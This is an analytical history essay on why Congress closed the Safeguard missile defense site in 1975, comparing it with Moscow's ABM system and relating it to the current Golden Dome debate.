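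The technical case against Safeguard was familiar by 1975. But the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the multiple-warhead missiles that critics had predicted, so supporters could no longer call the threat speculative.

Supporters had also lost their best reply to the charge that the system was too small, because they could no longer say it would grow. In January 1970 Laurence Lynn, who worked for Kissinger, observed that supporters had been able to present the first sites as a kind of research whose ultimate purpose was "the one most congenial to the speaker and his audience". Senators who wanted to defend cities and those who wanted to defend silos could both vote for that. After the treaty, the only mission left was defending one Minuteman field, and the Army and Bell had doubted for years that Safeguard could do it well.

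The Pentagon's public position had also changed. The administration had lobbied hard for Safeguard in 1969, but in 1975 the House committee took its main argument from Pentagon studies, and the department's own schedule made it awkward to call the site essential.

The Senate's membership had also changed since August 1969, when the amendment to bar deployment won 49 votes, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*. Kennedy's amendment won 52 in November 1975, and a few elections could easily account for a gain of three. Cooper and Smith, the two Republicans who had led the fight in 1969, had both left by then. But the totals don't show how many of the 52 were newcomers and how many were longer-serving members who had changed their minds. The questions also differed, since senators were deciding whether to deploy a system in 1969 and whether to keep one in 1975. The new Senate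 had supported Site Defense in June, so it was not simply hostile to missile defense. The same members also rejected Kennedy's first amendment and passed his second within five days.

### How historians explain the closure

Harler attributes the decision to technology, cost and arms control, with special emphasis on turnover in the Senate and a "slight-tinge" of partisan politics. "Slight" seems right, since McClellan and Kennedy were both Democrats and took opposite sides. Popular accounts, such as Gigafact's *Was North Dakota's Nekoma Pyramid ballistic missile defense site shut down* (2025), tend to give a similar list without the politics. Such lists are accurate enough, but they don't show how much each reason mattered or how one depended on another.

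Baucom mainly attributes the closure to the 1972 agreements, which kept the defense small and left the Soviet Union free to add warheads. Spinardi points to earlier divisions among Safeguard's supporters. The Army had been losing interest since the late 1960s as it focused on Vietnam and the conventional defense of Europe, and the office in charge of missile defense preferred a different design. The two explanations are compatible, since Baucom's accounts for the site's small military value and Spinardi's for why so few influential people were willing to support it anyway.

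The combination of multiple warheads and the treaty limits looks decisive. Without the treaty, the Army could have asked for more sites or for several modules of Site Defense. If missiles had carried only single warheads, 100 interceptors would have been a more effective defense, though the system would still have depended on one radar. That dependence weakened the defense further, but taken alone it was a problem the Army knew how to fix. Cost and the end of the arms talks contributed mostly by leaving supporters with fewer arguments.

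The Pentagon's plan matters most for the timing, because it weakened the administration's hand just when Schlesinger was asking for another year.

Turnover and party loyalty could have affected only a few votes, but the vote was close enough for that to matter. If three of the 52 senators who supported Kennedy's second amendment had switched sides, it would have failed, and the Senate would have entered talks with the House in favor of keeping the whole site on alert. Even if the Senate had prevailed in those talks, the interceptors might have stayed in full service only until the following summer.

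## What the closure shows about giving up technology in service

### The momentum argument

People on both sides of weapons debates have long believed that a weapon becomes very hard to give up once a military has deployed it. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote about the arms race, argued that a research project "tends to build up a momentum of its own" once it reaches the development phase and big money is involved. In 1969 Adam Yarmolinsky, a former aide to McNamara, wrote that starting the anti-ballistic missile production line "would unleash powerful forces pressing towards elaboration and expansion".

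Spinardi quotes both predictions and argues that Safeguard contradicts them. The Army had spent twenty years developing missile defenses, the program had cost billions, and the contractors had delivered hardware that met its specifications, roughly on time and within budget. If money and vested interests were enough to keep a weapon in service, Safeguard should have stayed open. Congress closed the site within months, and no other site followed. Spinardi concludes that the "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed services and the companies that supply them, is far from all-powerful.

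The closure shows that deployment can be reversed, but it is weaker evidence against what Lapp and Yarmolinsky wrote. Lapp described a tendency, which one exception doesn't disprove. Much of Safeguard's history fits his description. The program kept its hardware through two changes of mission. Work in North Dakota continued for more than five years after the Army and Bell had expressed their doubts to the White House, and for three years after the ABM Treaty had ruled out a national system.

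Yarmolinsky was right about the pressure to expand Safeguard, but that pressure failed. In January 1970, less than six months after the tied Senate vote, Nixon announced plans to add six sites to the first two. Congress approved only part of this expansion, and the treaty ended the rest.

Safeguard therefore had lost most of its momentum by the time it was completed, although technologies are usually expected to become harder to stop as they advance. It probably lost momentum because many supporters had valued the first sites as the start of a larger system, which was no longer planned by 1975.

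### Lock-in and binding commitments

Economists have a more precise version of the momentum idea, which they call lock-in. A technology that gets early investment improves, attracts more buyers and improves again, while its competitors fall behind. People and companies also invest in things that work only with that technology. Typists learn the QWERTY keyboard, and oil companies build filling stations for gasoline cars. Each of these investments makes switching harder.

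Little of this applied to Safeguard. It had one customer and one site, and nobody outside the program had built anything that depended on its interceptors. The nearby towns had borrowed money to serve its workforce, but that gave them no say in whether the site stayed open.

William Walker, who studied Britain's nuclear fuel reprocessing industry, explained large government projects differently. As Spinardi reports it, such projects depend less on the market than on political and organizational commitment, and they become locked in when that commitment is hard to break, as with a commercial contract or an international agreement. A government that has promised foreign customers a service for years ahead can't easily cancel the project, even if the original case for it no longer holds.

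Safeguard was funded by annual appropriations. The United States had not promised any ally the protection of the North Dakota interceptors, and the ABM Treaty permitted the site without requiring it. The main contractor, the company most likely to fight for the program, wanted to leave the missile defense business. Safeguard depended solely on Nixon's coalition in Congress, and Nixon had resigned in August 1974.

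Explaining a project's end by weak commitment is circular if the ending is the only evidence that commitment was weak. Walker's emphasis on contracts and agreements mostly avoids this problem, because an observer can look for them in advance. Someone examining Safeguard in 1974 could have found good reason to doubt its future, since no legal obligation prevented its closure and Schlesinger had stated that it would run at full capacity for only a year.

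The ABM Treaty also fits Walker's account, since it was the only binding commitment involved and it locked in the limit on missile defense for thirty years. Spinardi calls the arms control agreements, rather than the technology, Safeguard's enduring legacy.

### Testing a proposed parallel

The Safeguard closure can be evidence about another technology only if the two cases share the features that made the closure possible. Five questions cover most of these features.

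The Pentagon was lukewarm about the site in 1975. It was already planning to wind the site down, but Schlesinger asked for another year of operation, so he evidently saw some value in keeping it. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether an owner would give up a technology it considers essential. It is no evidence about a technology that earns its owner a profit.

The Soviet Union had accepted the same ceiling on launchers, but it did not have to close its own system and kept it. The American closure was therefore a unilateral step under a mutual limit. The limit made the step much safer because, as long as the Soviet Union could not build a national defense, American missiles could still get through, whether or not the United States had interceptors of its own. The closure is not a precedent for giving up a technology while a rival is free to expand it.

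Congress alone could cut Safeguard's funding, and it needed to succeed only once. Opponents put the closure into a bill that funded the entire military, which made a veto very unattractive. A single body rarely has this much control over a technology. If many companies own it, or several governments share its costs, there may be no single budget to cut.

The country had substitutes for the one field of 150 missiles that Safeguard protected, since it could also retaliate with other Minutemen, submarines and bombers. Losing the interceptors therefore left a small gap in a large force. Even so, Congress kept the long-range radar and gave up only the part it thought the country could do without.

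The treaty allowed the United States to restore the site or build a new one in the same deployment area. The equipment soon became unusable, but the engineers kept their knowledge and research continued. A senator who was unsure about missile defense could therefore vote to close Safeguard without permanently giving up the option.

These factors all made Safeguard easier to close. A case that shares only one or two of them, such as a high price and doubtful performance, is much less like Safeguard than it may seem.

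### The system around Moscow

The closest comparison is the Soviet ABM system, which Western governments called Galosh. The Soviet Union began deploying it around Moscow in the mid-1960s. Like Safeguard, it used nuclear-armed interceptors and large radars, and from 1972 the same treaty limited it to 100 launchers.

Soviet leaders were not absolutely committed to keeping their ABM system. In November 1969 their chief arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans that the Soviet Union had deployed it on the "humane" grounds of protecting people. But he also said it was important to curb ABM technology and perhaps even reverse it, and, as Burr notes in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000), he did not rule out a complete ban. The Soviet Union promptly accepted the American offer of 1970 to let each side defend its capital, which gave it a way to limit ABM systems and keep its own.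 It held to that offer when the Americans went on to propose a total ban.

American officials saw little military value in defending a capital. According to notes for a National Security Council meeting in January 1971, a defense of Washington "would buy only a few minutes' time" against a large attack. The notes also said that an enemy could use a single aircraft or a smuggled weapon instead, and that an accidental launch against the city was unlikely. Most of this also applied to Moscow. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads in 1970, years before the Soviet Union did, so it could have overwhelmed 100 interceptors at least as easily as the Soviet Union could.

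The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system anyway and later rebuilt it. The new version, the A-135, went on duty in 1995, when Russia was in a deep economic slump. Its main radar, north of Moscow, is a squat four-sided pyramid with a round antenna on each face, much like the radar at Nekoma. Russia has since retired the long-range interceptors, but it kept the short-range ones in service after the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and was still test-firing and modernizing them in the 2020s.

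Multiple warheads and a ceiling of 100 interceptors did most to destroy the case for Safeguard, but Moscow's system faced both and stayed in service. Those two factors were therefore not enough by themselves to cause the American closure, and some other difference between the two cases must have contributed.

One difference was that the Moscow system protected leaders, for whom a few extra minutes to reach a shelter or give an order may be worth a lot. Extra minutes do nothing for the missile silos that Safeguard defended. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons that could reach Moscow, though far fewer than the United States had. The system was nearly useless against an American attack, but it could still impose heavy costs on a weaker opponent. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to its submarine-launched missiles designed to get past the Moscow interceptors.

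The other difference was political. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature, so a deputy who disliked the Moscow system could not have forced a vote on its budget. The same small leadership decided whether to build the system and whether to keep it.

Two cases can't show which difference mattered more, but they are a reason not to treat Safeguard as typical. Safeguard closed after less than five months of full service, while the other ABM system that the treaty allowed has lasted, in two versions, for more than half a century, which is consistent with Lapp's argument.

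### What the United States did not give up

Work on missile defense continued after the closure ended the Safeguard deployment. Site Defense survived as a technology program, and Baucom describes the Army's work after 1976 as essentially research only, with no plans to deploy a system. He also notes that newspapers and intellectuals argued fiercely about missile defense when a deployment was in prospect and largely ignored it when there was only research. The closure took the subject out of the news for about seven years, which probably made the research easier to continue.

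Some of that research still concerned nuclear-armed interceptors for protecting ICBMs. Officials considered them for the MX, a new missile whose silos looked vulnerable to a Soviet attack. But engineers were losing interest in nuclear interceptors and turning to lasers, weapons in space, and interceptors that could home in on a warhead and destroy it by hitting it. In June 1984 an Army interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead this way over the Pacific, in a project that predated Reagan's program.

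Reagan's speech of March 1983 made missile defense a national project again, though it was still limited to research. The treaty remained in force, and Spinardi thinks the political mood shifted decisively only after the Soviet Union broke up. The expected attacker then became a country with a few missiles, such as North Korea or Iran. He argues that missile defense came to seem more effective mainly because the threat had shrunk, and only secondarily because the technology had improved.

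Congress had judged that Safeguard's 100 interceptors were too few against the Soviet Union, but that judgment did not apply to a smaller enemy. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and President George W. Bush approved the Ground-based Midcourse Defense the same year. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. By the end of 2017 there were 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than half as many as Safeguard had.

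The country therefore went without a defense against ICBMs for 28 years, which is a long time but falls well short of giving up the technology. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) put American spending on missile defense over roughly seven decades at more than $500 billion, in 2025 dollars. They write that no system has yet shown that it could stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Missile defense as a whole is a rather good example of momentum, although Safeguard itself is a poor one.

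### How people have used the case

Safeguard has rarely been used as a precedent. Spinardi remarks that historians have neglected it in favor of McNamara's decisions and Reagan's program. Popular accounts have also garbled its history. According to a later article in Time, Congress shut Safeguard down a day after Nixon unveiled the operational version, but Nixon had been out of office for more than a year by then. This account makes the closure look like a sudden reversal, although Schlesinger had notified Congress in February 1974 of a wind-down.

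Burr made a more careful comparison in December 2000, when the incoming Bush administration had to decide whether to deploy a missile defense. He noted that both systems were meant to stop a new nuclear power thought to be irrational, China in the 1960s and North Korea in 2000. In both periods, informed critics doubted that the radars could tell warheads from decoys. Burr thought the new system might end as Safeguard had, but considered this less likely because domestic opponents had lost influence. He was right about that, since by 2000 there was no longer a strong bloc in Congress to act on the technical doubts.

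The current debate is about Golden Dome, a much larger project that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. It is supposed to defend the United States against missiles of every kind, partly with satellites that would ram ICBMs while their engines are still burning. Its leaders have narrowed the first goals to protecting national leaders from a nuclear strike and the country from an attack by an emerging missile power. The first goal resembles the defense of Washington that Nixon's staff thought little of, and the second resembles Sentinel's mission against China.

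Even so, neither side discusses Safeguard much. The clearest mention is in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a set of seminar slides by a physicist who opposes the project. Lamb lists Safeguard among eight American programs that pursued the "dream of a technological solution" to nuclear missiles and notes that the ABM Treaty limited it, but draws no lesson from its closure. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) identifies Golden Dome's nearest ancestor as Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for space-based interceptors that came out of Reagan's program. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* reports that supporters appeal to better technology and to two decades of operational practice, which began with the Alaska interceptors rather than Safeguard.

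Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty encouraged Russia and China to develop weapons that could evade defenses. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian delivery systems as a response to the withdrawal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, so neither country now has a legal limit on its offensive or defensive weapons. If the United States abandoned Golden Dome, it would do so without the mutual limit that made closing Safeguard relatively safe.

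Congress could still end Golden Dome by withholding money, as it did with Safeguard in 1975. In August 2026 the general in charge said there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). By that month the program had already committed 90 percent of its current funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). By November it was operating under a stopgap federal budget, but its deputy director said the money committed earlier was keeping work on track (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

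On Walker's account, those contracts are worth watching, though the government can normally cancel a defense contract if it pays the costs of stopping. The satellites would be easier to give up in one respect because, as Lair and colleagues point out, they would fall out of orbit and need constant replacement. Congress could let the system lapse by not buying more. But those replacements would also give manufacturers and launch companies regular income to defend. Bell had no prospect of such income from Safeguard and wanted to leave the program.
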